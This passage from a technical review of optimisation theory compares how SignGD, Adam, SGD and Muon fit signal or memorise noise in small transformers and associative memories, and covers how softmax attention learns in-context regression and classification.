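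In stage I, the values of all the training noise tokens become positive and begin to grow in a straight line, while queries and keys barely move. The noise tokens now have higher values than the signal, so moving attention from signal to noise lowers the training loss. For one neuron, write $q_\mu,k_\mu$ for the query and key signal and $q_\xi,k_\xi$ for the query and key noise of an example. SignGD then moves them in these directions:

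| Quantity | Moves with the sign of |
|---|---|
| Query noise $q_\xi$ | $k_\xi-k_\mu$ |
| Key noise $k_\xi$ | $a_\xi q_\xi+a_\mu q_\mu$ |
| Query signal $q_\mu$ | the sum of $k_\xi-k_\mu$ over all examples |
| Key signal $k_\mu$ | minus the sum of $a_\xi q_\xi+a_\mu q_\mu$ over all examples |

The factors $a_\xi=s_{\xi\mu}s_{\xi\xi}$ and $a_\mu=s_{\mu\mu}s_{\mu\xi}$ equal one quarter when attention is split evenly, and each is zero when the corresponding token puts all its attention on a single token.

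In stage II, query noise and key noise align in sign. The noise terms are larger than the signal terms, so query noise moves in the direction of key noise's sign, and key noise moves in the direction of query noise's sign. If they start with the same sign, both grow in magnitude. Otherwise, both shrink until the smaller one crosses zero, and then both grow with the sign of the larger.

The simulation has 100 neurons and 20 examples, or 2,000 pairs. At the start, 1,035 pairs had matching signs, about as many as chance would give. By step 10, 1,967 pairs matched, 990 of them positive and 977 negative. In 62 pairs that started with matching signs, both signs had reversed by step 10, whereas the theory predicts that such pairs simply grow. The overlaps between noise tokens may be responsible, and so may the signal terms, which aren't negligible when the noise is only twice as long as the signal.

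In Stage III, a majority vote over the examples sets the signs of each neuron's query and key signals. A neuron's key noise has about the same size in every example, so the sign of its sum over the examples depends on which sign is more common. If the noise is positive in 12 examples and negative in 8, the neuron's query signal becomes positive. Its key signal becomes negative because of the minus sign in the last row of the table. Attention is still close to even at the end of this stage.

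In stage IV, attention shifts from the signal to the noise. The noise token's score for itself is a sum of 100 products $q_\xi k_\xi$, nearly all of them positive after stage II. Each product grows with the square of time. By step 150 the sum is about 4.6, so the noise token places about 1% of its attention on the signal. The signal token's attention stays near one half for longer because the query signal grows 14 times more slowly than the query noise.

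The remaining noise terms then change sign. Take a neuron with a positive query signal and an example in which its key noise is negative, one of the 8 in the minority. As the noise token's attention on the signal vanishes, so does $a_\xi$, and the query signal comes to dominate the second row of the table. By the rates above, this should happen at about step 140, and Li and colleagues report about step 150. The key noise then reverses direction and takes another 150 steps to return to zero, at about step 300. The first row of the table then changes sign, so the query noise, which has been growing for 300 steps, reverses direction and crosses zero at about step 600.

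By the end, all of a neuron's noise terms have the same sign as its query signal, and the signal token also attends to the noise. The last reversal depends on SignGD taking a full step however small the gradient is, because the gradient of the query noise contains the factor $a_\xi$, which is almost zero by then.

### Exponential training loss, constant test loss

The main theorem requires very strong noise, with a length $\sigma_p\sqrt s$ of at least order $n^2$ times the signal's. It also requires a sparsity $s$ of order $\sqrt d/n^2$ and small initial weights. With probability at least $1-n^{-1/3}$, SignGD then reaches a training loss of $\epsilon$ after

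$$T=O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\sigma_p\,s}\right)$$

steps, when the test loss is still at least 0.1. By that time every training noise token has a value of at least constant order, while the signal's value is only of order $\log(1/\epsilon)/(\sigma_p s)$.

The training loss falls exponentially because SignGD's steps don't shrink as the loss falls. The output $f$ on each training example grows linearly, and the logistic loss is roughly $e^{-yf}$ once the output is large, where $y$ is the label. Reaching a loss of 0.001 therefore takes 50% more steps than reaching 0.01. In the previous section's gradient-descent theorem, where the steps shrink with the gradient, it takes ten times as many.

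The proof that the test loss is high bounds the model's output on a new example. With high probability, the example's noise token shares no coordinates with the training noise, so memorisation contributes nothing to the output. The signal is small and contributes at most twice its value. The output is therefore below 1, which puts the logistic loss above about 0.31.

This argument works only for a fixed target $\epsilon$. The signal's value also keeps growing under SignGD, so the proof requires $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to be small compared with $\sigma_p s$. It doesn't cover training far beyond that point.

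The theorem also states that both tokens eventually place nearly all their attention on the noise. The signal token does so after roughly $1/(\eta\sqrt{m_k\sigma_p s})$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the theorem's conditions, this is much larger than $T$, so the network fits the training set long before the signal token's attention has moved.

The simulated setting is far outside these conditions. Ignoring constants, the conditions require noise tokens to be 400 times as long as the signal for a training set of 20 examples, but in the simulation they are only twice as long. The conditions also require a dimension of about one billion for 80 non-zero coordinates. The four stages appear anyway, so they probably don't need conditions this strict. Li and colleagues also saw much of the same behaviour with dense noise, longer inputs and deeper models, which later sections discuss.

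### How often the predictions are wrong

As in the previous section, a high test loss need not mean many wrong predictions. In an appendix, Li and colleagues show that the error rate depends on the initial scale $\sigma_0$. On a new example, the signal contributes about $\log(1/\epsilon)/(\sigma_p s)$ to the output. The new noise token contributes a random amount of about $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{s/m_v}$ through the random initial weights.

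If $\sigma_0$ is far below $\sqrt{m_v}/(\sigma_p^2s^{3/2})$, the signal's contribution is larger and nearly every prediction is correct, but if $\sigma_0$ is far above it, predictions are close to random guesses. The theorem's conditions allow both cases, so the error rate can be anywhere from almost zero to one half. The appendix's definition of the error has its inequality reversed, so the formula gives the accuracy instead, but the argument still works.

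In the simulated setting, noise tokens overlap, which makes the predictions less accurate. Without overlap they should be accurate, since $\sigma_0$ is about 0.002 and the dividing line is about 0.12. After 2,000 steps, the signal's value is about 0.4, and so is the size of each entry of $v$ on a noise coordinate that occurs in the training set. About 45 of a new noise token's 80 coordinates occur in the training set, and together they shift the output by about 0.6 in a random direction. By this rough estimate, the network misclassifies about one new example in four.

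### Does SignGD need cleaner data than gradient descent?

Li and colleagues conclude that SignGD and Adam require higher-quality data than gradient descent, and advise practitioners using either optimiser to consider improving their data. Their theorem doesn't support this comparison, because it requires the noise to be at least of order $n^2$ times as long as the signal. $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ can then be at most of order $1/n^3$, or 1/8,000 with 20 examples. That is far below the threshold of Jiang and colleagues, under which gradient descent also ends with a high test loss.

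It seems that both methods fail under the theorem's conditions and that the evidence for a difference between them comes from experiments. This is an inference, because the two theorems use different data. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the noise is dense and each label has its own signal vector. Nobody has proved the gradient-descent result for the sparse model.

Gradient descent favours the signal when $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above 1, and SignGD favours the noise when $\|\xi\|_1$ is larger than $\|\mu\|_1$, so the two methods should differ when both conditions hold. The simulated setting meets both, with ratios of 5 to 1 and 14 to 1 respectively. In a variant with ten times as many non-zero noise coordinates and the same noise length, Li and colleagues found only a small gap between training and test loss for gradient descent.

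Zou and colleagues prove a difference of this kind for Adam in a two-layer convolutional network. Their noise patches have a slightly smaller Euclidean norm than the signal but a larger sum of absolute entries. Gradient descent and Adam both fit the training set perfectly, but gradient descent has a test error close to zero, while Adam's is close to one half.

Adam generalizes poorly here partly because every noise patch in the data also contains a weak copy of the signal with the wrong sign. A network that fits the training set through the noise patches learns this reversed signal too, and applies it to new examples. Li and colleagues use data without a reversed signal, and they prove no such contrast for transformers.

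"Noise" in this claim means irrelevant content in the inputs, not the gradient noise that comes from training on random batches. Sign-based methods can handle gradient noise well. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that SignGD with momentum still converges when the gradient errors are occasionally very large. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) compares the batch version of SignGD with stochastic gradient descent in a linear-regression model and finds that, when gradient noise is the bottleneck, the loss falls faster with additional computing power under sign updates.

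### The noisy-digit experiment

The main evidence from real images comes from MNIST. Li and colleagues took 2,000 training images of the digits 3 and 7, multiplied every pixel by a factor $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $1-\lambda$ to a border seven pixels wide. They cut each image into sixteen patches of 7 × 7 pixels, so only the twelve outer patches contain added noise. They used the transformer from the theory, with ten query and key neurons.

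All three optimisers used the full training set at every step. SignGD and Adam ran for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 at every noise level. Gradient descent ran for 500 steps, with learning rates from 0.1 for the cleanest images to 1 for the noisiest, because no single rate worked at all noise levels. Every run reached a training loss below 0.05.

Over three runs per setting, gradient descent had a lower test loss than SignGD at every noise level, with the largest difference under strong noise. Adam's test loss was also high, especially under strong noise. These results are consistent with the claim that sign-based methods are more sensitive to noisy data, but there are several reasons for caution.

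Li and colleagues report test loss but not accuracy. Over 200 steps at a rate of 0.01, each value weight can move by as much as 2, and the output adds up contributions from sixteen tokens, so SignGD's outputs can become very large. If a network misclassifies one image in a hundred with an output of −50, those errors alone add 0.5 to its average test loss. The runs also stopped at different training losses. Some of the difference in test loss may therefore reflect overconfidence instead of a higher error rate.

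The separate tuning also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Gradient descent used a learning rate chosen for each noise level, while SignGD and Adam used one rate for all noise levels. Tuning all three the same way might narrow the gap.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit this experiment very well either. In the theory, each example's noise has its own coordinates, and the value vector memorises it there. Here the value vector has only 49 coordinates for 2,000 images, so different images' noise must share coordinates. The network may still use the noise through attention, or SignGD may do worse for some other reason.

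The claim is also difficult to test on larger models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent often fails to reach a low training loss on real transformer tasks, which makes it hard to compare test performance fairly.

### "Train faster, generalise better"

Li and colleagues present their theorem as a counterexample to the argument "train faster, generalise better". The phrase comes from Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, who bound the expected gap between training and test loss for stochastic gradient descent on one random example at a time. For smooth, convex losses and small enough steps, the gap is at most

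$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $L$ is a limit on the length of the gradient. With $L=1$, 1,000 examples and 100 steps of size 0.1, the gap is at most 0.02. They prove a similar bound for non-convex losses if the step size shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

The factor $1/n$ comes from comparing two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. Stochastic gradient descent picks that example with probability $1/n$ at each step, so the two runs drift apart slowly on average. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this kind of bound to momentum, which can loosen it by a constant factor.

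SignGD lacks this protection. In the sparse model, the sign of the update on a noise coordinate depends only on the one example that uses that coordinate. Replacing the example changes the final weights on its 80 coordinates, however many other examples there are. Hardt and colleagues state that their bounds are specific to the algorithm, and that an arbitrary algorithm could fit the training set by memorising it, so their theorem doesn't conflict with the result for SignGD. The result does contradict a looser rule of thumb, that whichever of two optimisers fits the training data faster will also generalise better.

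Whether this comparison is a counterexample to the rule of thumb depends on what counts as faster. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every optimiser in their training curves. In the simulated setting above, gradient descent at this rate initially moves the signal's value about 40 times more slowly than SignGD, because the gradients are small. In a version of the task with ten tokens, they gave gradient descent a learning rate of 1, and it fitted the training set much faster than SignGD or Adam. SignGD's speed advantage is clearest late in training, when its steps stay the same size while gradient descent's shrink.

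## Does the result carry over to Adam as it is used?

The SignGD theorem covers updates computed from the whole training set, without momentum or weight decay. Practitioners normally run Adam on small random batches with momentum, which averages gradients over many steps, and often add weight decay. Each of these differences can affect whether a network learns the signal or memorises noise.

### Batch size

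*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies Adam on nearly the same sparse data, with $s$ noise coordinates per example and the weak reversed signal that Zou and colleagues put in every noise patch. The model is a two-layer convolutional network without attention, so the results don't apply directly to transformers.

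With small enough weight decay, Adam fits every training label, but its test error depends on the batch size. The test error is close to one half or higher if each batch contains a constant fraction of the training set, and tends to zero if the batches are small enough relative to the training set.

The reason is that the signal occurs in every example, so its weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. A noise coordinate belongs to a single example, so the loss gives its weight a gradient only once per pass. A pass over $n$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $n/B$ steps. If Adam behaves like SignGD, one pass changes a filter's inner products with the signal and with a noise patch by about

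$$\Delta_{\text{signal}}\approx\eta\,\frac nB,\qquad \Delta_{\text{noise}}\approx\eta\,\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sigma_p\,s$$

Only the signal term depends on the batch size. With $n=200$, $s=100$ and $\sigma_p=0.1$, the noise term is about $8\eta$ per pass. The signal term is $2\eta$ per pass with batches of 100, so the noise grows four times as fast as the signal. With batches of 2, the signal term is $100\eta$, so the signal grows about 12 times as fast as the noise.

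Tang and colleagues ran a simulation with these values for 10,000 passes. The network misclassified 95% of test examples with batches of 100 and none with batches of 2. The large-batch error rate is far above 50% because the network learned the reversed signal. The simulation tests the theory only loosely, since the proof assumes that noise patches don't overlap and here each coordinate occurs in about 20 of them. The small-batch run also made 50 times as many updates.

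The same count gives a rough estimate of how small batches would affect the transformer in the previous section. A noise token's value grew 14 times as fast as the signal's when each batch contained all 20 examples. With one example per batch, the signal's value would receive 20 updates per pass and each noise token's value only one, so the signal's value would grow about 1.4 times as fast as a noise token's.

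Adam's long averages weaken this effect. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the average of squared gradients spans about 1,000 steps. If a coordinate has a gradient at only one step in 20, the square root of that average is about $1/\sqrt{20}$ of the gradient's size. Each of these gradients then moves the weight by about $4.5\eta$ in total instead of $\eta$, and the noise would still lead by about 3 to 1. This estimate covers only the start of training, before attention has changed.

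Related evidence comes from linear classifiers. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) compares full-batch Adam with Adam on one example at a time. Full-batch Adam finds the classifier with the largest margin under a limit on the largest single weight. On a specially structured family of data sets, the one-example version provably finds the largest margin under a limit on the weights' Euclidean length, which is the solution gradient descent finds.

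### The CIFAR-10 curves

Tang and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 16 to 8,192. Each run lasted 100 passes through the training data, and they reported the best result from three learning rates. Test error rose with batch size, and rose sharply beyond a certain point, for both Adam and AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay differently. The trend was the same when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds and when they trained ResNet-50 on 100,000 ImageNet images.

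These curves agree with the theory but don't show that its mechanism is the cause. A run with batches of 16 makes more than 300,000 updates in 100 passes through the data, while a run with batches of 8,192 makes fewer than 1,000, so some of the large-batch networks may have trained too little. The experiment also doesn't include plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which would help to separate a weakness of Adam from a general effect of large batches. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern vision networks perform well with large batches, contrary to their prediction.

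### Weight decay

The original form of Adam adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient of each weight $w$ before rescaling the gradient. AdamW instead subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ directly from the weight.

In the original form, even a tiny $\lambda$ can erase memorised noise. Between the steps that use an example, the loss gives that example's noise coordinates no gradient. Once the old gradient has faded from Adam's averages, only $\lambda w$ remains, and Adam's rescaling can turn it into a full-sized step towards zero. The signal's weight gets a new gradient from the loss at every step, which outweighs the decay. The theorem requires many steps per pass so that the old gradients have time to fade.

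Too much weight decay stops Adam from learning at all. The network raises its inner products to a power $q\ge3$, so with initial weights of size $\sigma_0$ the gradient of the loss is of order $\sigma_0^{q-1}$. The decay term is $\lambda\sigma_0$, which dominates the gradient once $\lambda$ is well above $\sigma_0^{q-2}$, or about 0.01 for $\sigma_0=0.01$ and $q=3$, ignoring constants. In the simulations, Adam failed to train at $\lambda=0.05$, while AdamW still trained at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, Adam's test error jumped once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW's stayed stable up to 0.5.

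Weight decay does not make training with large batches generalize. In the proof for AdamW, the decay becomes strong only after the network has learned the reversed signal, and training then converges to a nearby solution that keeps it. In simulations, AdamW's test error was 55% with batches of 100 and zero with batches of 2.

### Momentum

Momentum makes Adam's step sizes differ from SignGD's when gradients change over time. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, analyse the ratio $m/\sqrt u$ of Adam's two running averages in the limit of small steps. For a weight with gradient $g$, leaving out smaller terms and the effect of the starting averages, it is

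$$\frac{m}{\sqrt u}\approx\operatorname{sgn}(g)\left[1+(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\frac{d\log|g|}{dt}\right]$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the time spans of the averages. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, they are about 10 and 1,000 steps. If the gradient shrinks by 0.01% per step, Adam's step is therefore about 10% shorter than SignGD's. When $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the second term vanishes.

In the SignGD result, the exponential fall of the training loss and the last of the four stages both depend on steps staying full-sized when gradients are small. With Adam's default settings, the average of squared gradients still contains much larger values from earlier in training, which shrinks the steps, so both could slow down considerably.

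Momentum seems to matter less for the effect of batch size. Tang and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on CIFAR-10, and test error still rose with batch size.

### Adam's advantage in training speed

Test error after a network has fitted its training set is a separate question from how quickly the training loss falls. Speed matters more in language-model pretraining, because a model may see most of its text only once and has little chance to memorise individual examples.

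In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared the final training losses of Adam and SGD with momentum. They trained a transformer and another type of network on each of four datasets: web text, the ImageNet-21K collection of labelled photographs, the human genome and a set of drug-like molecules. They tuned the learning rate and momentum at every batch size, setting $\beta_1=\beta_2$ in Adam so that both optimisers had two settings to tune. The number of training examples stayed fixed, so larger batches meant fewer updates.

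Larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam on all four kinds of data. The batch size at which the two performed equally well was highest for photographs, whether or not the model used attention. Adam led on genome data even with a batch size of 1, while SGD led with a ResNet-50 on photographs even at 65,536. SGD's lead with small batches also depends partly on tuning. When Zhang and colleagues tuned $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately on web text, Adam roughly matched SGD at batch sizes of 16 and 1, with $\beta_2$ close to 1.

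"Large batch" means something different here than in Tang and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the number of steps per pass through the data. A batch of 1,024 sequences is large in the web-text experiment, but one pass still takes about 3,800 steps. On CIFAR-10, a pass with batches of 8,192 takes seven steps. Adam can therefore have a speed advantage at a large batch size without being in the range where the theorem predicts memorisation. Zhang and colleagues report performance on held-out data in two cases, a vision transformer and a language model, and in both it followed the same trend as the training loss.

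They explain the crossover by comparing convergence guarantees for SignGD and normalised SGD, both with momentum. Sign updates move every weight by a full step even if its gradient is mostly sampling noise, so they benefit more from the lower noise of large batches. Whether they overtake SGD depends on the curvature of the loss. For a quadratic loss with $d$ weights, sign updates have the better guarantee at large batch sizes if the total curvature over all directions is less than about $d^{1/3}$ times the largest curvature in any one direction, a factor of 10 for 1,000 weights. The comparison is only suggestive, because a better guarantee does not ensure a lower loss.

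### Why single causes fail

Zhang and colleagues also tested several proposed explanations of Adam's advantage. One is that softmax attention makes transformers hard for SGD to train. Another, which Frederik Kunstner and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that language has many rare words and SGD lowers the loss on them very slowly.

| Network and data | Batch size | SGD's final training loss compared with Adam's |
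|---|---|---|
| Transformer, web text | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| Same network with gated convolutions instead of attention, web text | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| Transformer, genome read one letter at a time | 256 | 11% higher |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 256 | 12% lower |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 1,024 | 13% lower |
| ResNet-50 with three design changes, photographs | 1,024 | 12% higher |

Adam still outperforms SGD on text when softmax attention is removed, and SGD can outperform Adam in a vision transformer that has it. Skewed token frequencies aren't necessary for Adam's advantage either. The genome data has only five symbols, which are almost equally common apart from a marker for unread positions.

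A skewed class distribution also does not guarantee a large gap between Adam and SGD. On a version of ImageNet with a few common classes and many rare ones, Adam's final loss was 0.183 lower than SGD's with an older vision transformer. After Zhang and colleagues modernised the network and clipped the gradient norm, the difference was 0.012.

The last row of the table shows how much the architecture matters. Three changes to ResNet-50 together reversed the advantage on the same photographs: a different normalisation layer, a smoother activation function and convolutions that treat each channel separately.

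### Rare facts and Muon

Rare items may still account for part of Adam's advantage on text. Recent work develops this idea for Muon, an optimiser that equalises the directions of a matrix update instead of its individual entries. Muon takes a running average of a weight matrix's gradients and decomposes it as $\sum_i s_iu_iv_i^\top$. The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$, and each $s_i$ is the strength of one direction. Muon then sets every non-zero strength to 1:

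$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$$

In practice, a short iterative calculation approximates this sum.

Theorists study how this affects rare facts with an associative memory, a matrix that maps a vector for a question, such as "capital of France", to a vector for its answer. The matrix stores each fact as a separate term in a sum. The gradient contains similar terms, but each is multiplied by the fact's frequency in the data, so gradient descent makes smaller updates for rare facts than for common ones, a difference that Muon largely removes.

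Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, a group led by Binghui Li, prove how much this helps. They consider $K$ facts whose question vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, and likewise for the answer vectors. The facts fall into groups of equal frequency, with far fewer groups than facts per group. Training starts from a zero matrix and uses the population loss, correct answers, a learning rate of 1 and no momentum. After $t$ steps, the loss on a fact with frequency $p_j$ is, up to constant factors,

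$$L_j^{\text{GD}}(t)\asymp\frac{1}{p_j\,t},\qquad L_j^{\text{Muon}}(t)\asymp K e^{-(1+o(1))t}$$

where $o(1)$ vanishes as $K$ grows. Take 10,000 facts, one with a frequency of 1 in 2,000 and another with a frequency of 1 in 200,000. Ignoring constants, gradient descent needs 200,000 steps to reach a loss of 0.01 on the first and 20 million on the second. Muon needs about 14 steps for either. A larger learning rate would speed up gradient descent, but the second fact would still take 100 times as long as the first. Some of Muon's speed comes from taking steps that don't shrink with the gradient. In simulations, dividing the whole gradient by its length also made gradient descent faster, but learning remained slower and less even than with Muon.

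SignGD can also balance common and rare facts, but only for some choices of vectors. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one SignGD step treats all facts equally when each fact uses its own coordinates. When the vectors share coordinates, a step large enough to learn one fact almost perfectly can leave the model very unlikely to answer another correctly. Muon avoids this problem whenever the vectors are at right angles to each other.

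They also trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The transformer learned frequently mentioned people well with SGD, Adam and Muon. On rarely mentioned people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did better than Adam.

In a separate experiment on web text, Wang and colleagues applied Muon to parts of the network and used Adam for the rest. The validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all attention and feedforward matrices. Using Muon only on the query and key matrices gave 3.89, while using it only on the value, output and feedforward matrices gave 3.59. Most of the gain came from the matrices that researchers think store facts, which fits the associative-memory account.

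### Why equal updates can help or hurt

Suppose a fact and a noise token each occur in one of 1,000 training examples. Averaging over the training set makes both gradients small, and an equalising update enlarges both. The optimiser uses only the gradients, so it cannot distinguish the two. Learning the fact helps whenever the same question comes up again, but memorising the noise token is of no use and may do harm, because the token never recurs.

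The theories reach opposite conclusions partly because they assume different data. Everything rare is noise in the SignGD analysis, whereas it is a fact worth learning in the associative-memory analyses. Binghui Li and colleagues allow wrong answers in one version of their theorem, but they still train on the population loss, so there is no finite set of mislabelled examples to memorise. Real text contains both rare facts and irrelevant details, and these theorems do not determine which has the larger effect.

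Smaller batches can weaken the benefit for rare facts as well as the harm from noise. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many facts a matrix can recall after one update. It uses random vectors that need not be at right angles, so the matrix can store more facts than it has dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and the frequency of the $i$-th most common fact is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Muon stores about 10,000 facts and SGD about 10, but Muon needs a batch of about a million examples to reach that number. With a batch of 32, both store about 10, because most of the rarer facts do not appear in the batch.

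## Nonlinear self-attention trained to learn from examples in the prompt

In the associative-memory analyses, training stores each fact in the weights. A language model can also use facts that appear only in its prompt. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a capable model continues with the French translation of that word. Performing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

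Theorists usually study it by training a small transformer directly on such prompts. Each prompt contains $N$ inputs with their labels and a query $x_q$ without one:

$$\big(x_1,f(x_1),\;\dots,\;x_N,f(x_N),\;x_q\big)$$

The transformer has to predict $f(x_q)$ from the examples in the prompt. Because $f$ changes from prompt to prompt, the weights can't simply store it, so training has to find a general way of using the examples. These theories don't cover how language models learn to do this from ordinary text.

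### From linear to softmax attention

The earlier theories removed the softmax. If one merged key-query matrix $Q$ sets the scores and the value matrix only passes on labels $y_i=f(x_i)$, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^\top Q\,x_q$$

This is linear in $Q$, so the squared loss is quadratic in $Q$ and depends on the inputs only through averages of their products. When $Q$ is a multiple of the identity, the formula gives the prediction of a linear regression after one step of gradient descent from zero. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found experimentally that a trained linear attention layer performs identically to one such step. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum of the population loss from a suitable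 starting point, even when the value matrix is also trained.

With softmax attention, changing one score changes every example's weight, so the average loss over random prompts no longer reduces to a few averages of the inputs. Proofs for softmax attention therefore tend to use inputs with very few possible values.

### Regression as a look-up

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, draw every input from a fixed set of $K$ orthonormal feature vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$, where $v_k$ occurs with probability $p_k$. Each prompt has its own random vector $w$, and the label of an input $x$ is $\langle w,x\rangle$. They train the merged key-query matrix from zero by gradient descent on the population loss, and keep the value matrix fixed so that it passes on only labels. The query can't attend to itself.

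Although this is formally linear regression, the task is really a look-up. Since the features are at right angles, $w$ gives each of them an unrelated label $w_k=\langle w,v_k\rangle$, and the label of one feature reveals nothing about another's. The transformer has to find examples with the query's feature and copy their label. If $a_m$ is the total attention on examples with feature $m$, the prediction is $\sum_m a_mw_m$, and the expected loss for a query with feature $k$ is

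$$\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big[(1-a_k)^2+\sum_{m\ne k}a_m^2\Big]$$

which is zero only if all the attention is on the matching examples.

When all features are about equally common, training has two phases. Attention on the matching examples starts at about $1/K$. In the first phase, which takes on the order of $K^2\log K/\eta$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the score for the matching feature grows to about $\log K$. The exponential of this score is about $K$, enough to offset the larger number of other examples and give the matching ones a constant share of the attention. In the second phase, the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after roughly $K\log(K/\sqrt\epsilon)/(\eta\,\epsilon)$ further steps.

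The trained transformer also works for a vector $w$ unlike any in training, because it copies a label regardless of the label's value. But the inputs must come from the same $K$ features, and the prompts must be long, with $N$ at least a polynomial in $K$, so that every feature occurs in close to its expected share of the examples.

### Common and rare features

Let $A_k=v_k^\top Qv_k$ be the score that a query with feature $k$ gives to matching examples. One training step changes it by

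$$\Delta A_k=\eta\,p_k\,\mathbb E\Big[a_k\Big(\sum_{m\ne k}a_m^2+(1-a_k)^2\Big)\Big]$$

The frequency $p_k$ of feature $k$ enters this formula twice. It is the first factor because only a share $p_k$ of prompts have a query with that feature. It also determines the initial value of $a_k$, because attention starts uniform and so $a_k$ equals the feature's share of the examples, about $p_k$.

Suppose one common feature makes up half of all inputs, and 50 rare ones make up 1% each. At the start, the expression in the large brackets is 0.255 for the common feature and 1.235 for a rare one, because the error is larger on rare features. With a learning rate of 1, the common feature's score grows by $0.5\times0.5\times0.255\approx0.064$ per step and a rare feature's by $0.01\times0.01\times1.235\approx0.00012$, about 500 times more slowly. The gap depends on having several rare features. With only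 two features, at 90% and 10%, the rare one's larger error exactly offsets its lower frequency, and both scores start growing at the same rate.

Iterating the updates shows how the attention changes. A query with the common feature places 90% of its attention on matching examples after about 140 steps. For a query with a rare feature, the approximate figures are:

| Step | Attention on the common feature | Attention on the query's own feature |
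|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 5,500 | 10% | 9% |
| 7,500 | 4% | 54% |
| 14,000 | 1% | 90% |

At first, training mainly reduces the rare query's attention to the common feature. The attention on each wrong feature adds its square to the loss, so the half that goes to the common feature adds far more than the 49% spread over the other rare features. The score for the common feature initially falls ten times as fast as the score for the query's own feature rises.

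Huang and colleagues prove that the same sequence occurs in general, when one feature has a constant share and the others about $1/K$ each. They divide the training path of a rare feature into four phases:

1. The score for the common feature falls to about $-\tfrac12\log K$, which reduces the attention on it to roughly $1/\sqrt K$.
2. The gradients of the two scores are now of similar size, and the growth of the score for the query's own feature takes over.
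3. That score reaches $\log K$, and the matching examples get a constant share of the attention.
4. The prediction error converges to nearly zero.

The common feature needs only the last phase because its attention starts at a constant share. Predictions for rare features take far longer to learn but end up just as accurate. That equal accuracy depends on training with the population loss, since a finite training set might contain too few prompts that query a particular rare feature.

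### Classification with irrelevant patterns

In real inputs, the relevant feature rarely appears alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, add an irrelevant pattern to each input and a ReLU perceptron after the softmax attention. This is Hongkang Li's group, which also proved the sample bound for shallow vision transformers. An input is

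$$x=\mu_j+\kappa\,\nu_k$$

where $\mu_j$ is one of $M_1$ relevant patterns, $\nu_k$ is an irrelevant one, and $\kappa$ is a random number between at most $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. All patterns have the same length and are at right angles to each other. A task picks two relevant patterns and labels one +1 and the other −1. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels. Six relevant patterns make 30 tasks, since the order of the two matters.

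They train the query, key and value matrices and the first layer of the perceptron by stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss, and keep only the output signs fixed. The query, key and value matrices start as small multiples of the identity, at least on the coordinates that matter, so matching patterns score slightly higher from the start of training. This initialization is a cleaner version of the near-orthonormal one in the vision analysis.

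The transformer can learn all the tasks from a small fraction of them, provided that the training tasks label every relevant pattern +1 and −1 equally often. With $M_1$ relevant patterns, a cycle of $M_1$ tasks is enough. The first task labels pattern 1 as +1 and pattern 2 as −1, the next labels pattern 2 as +1 and pattern 3 as −1, and so on, until the last labels pattern $M_1$ as +1 and pattern 1 as −1. These make up $1/(M_1-1)$ of all the tasks, or 6 of 30 when there are six patterns. The paper's text mistakenly includes a square root in this fraction.

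The prompts must contain enough relevant examples. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a training example contains one of the task's two decisive patterns. Each training prompt needs at least on the order of $(\log M_1)/\alpha$ examples, and the number of training steps grows as $\alpha^{-2/3}$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore doubles the required prompt length and increases the number of training steps by about 60%. If at least a fraction $\alpha'/2$ of a test prompt's examples share the query's relevant pattern, the test prompt can be shorter, with a length of order $1/\alpha'$.

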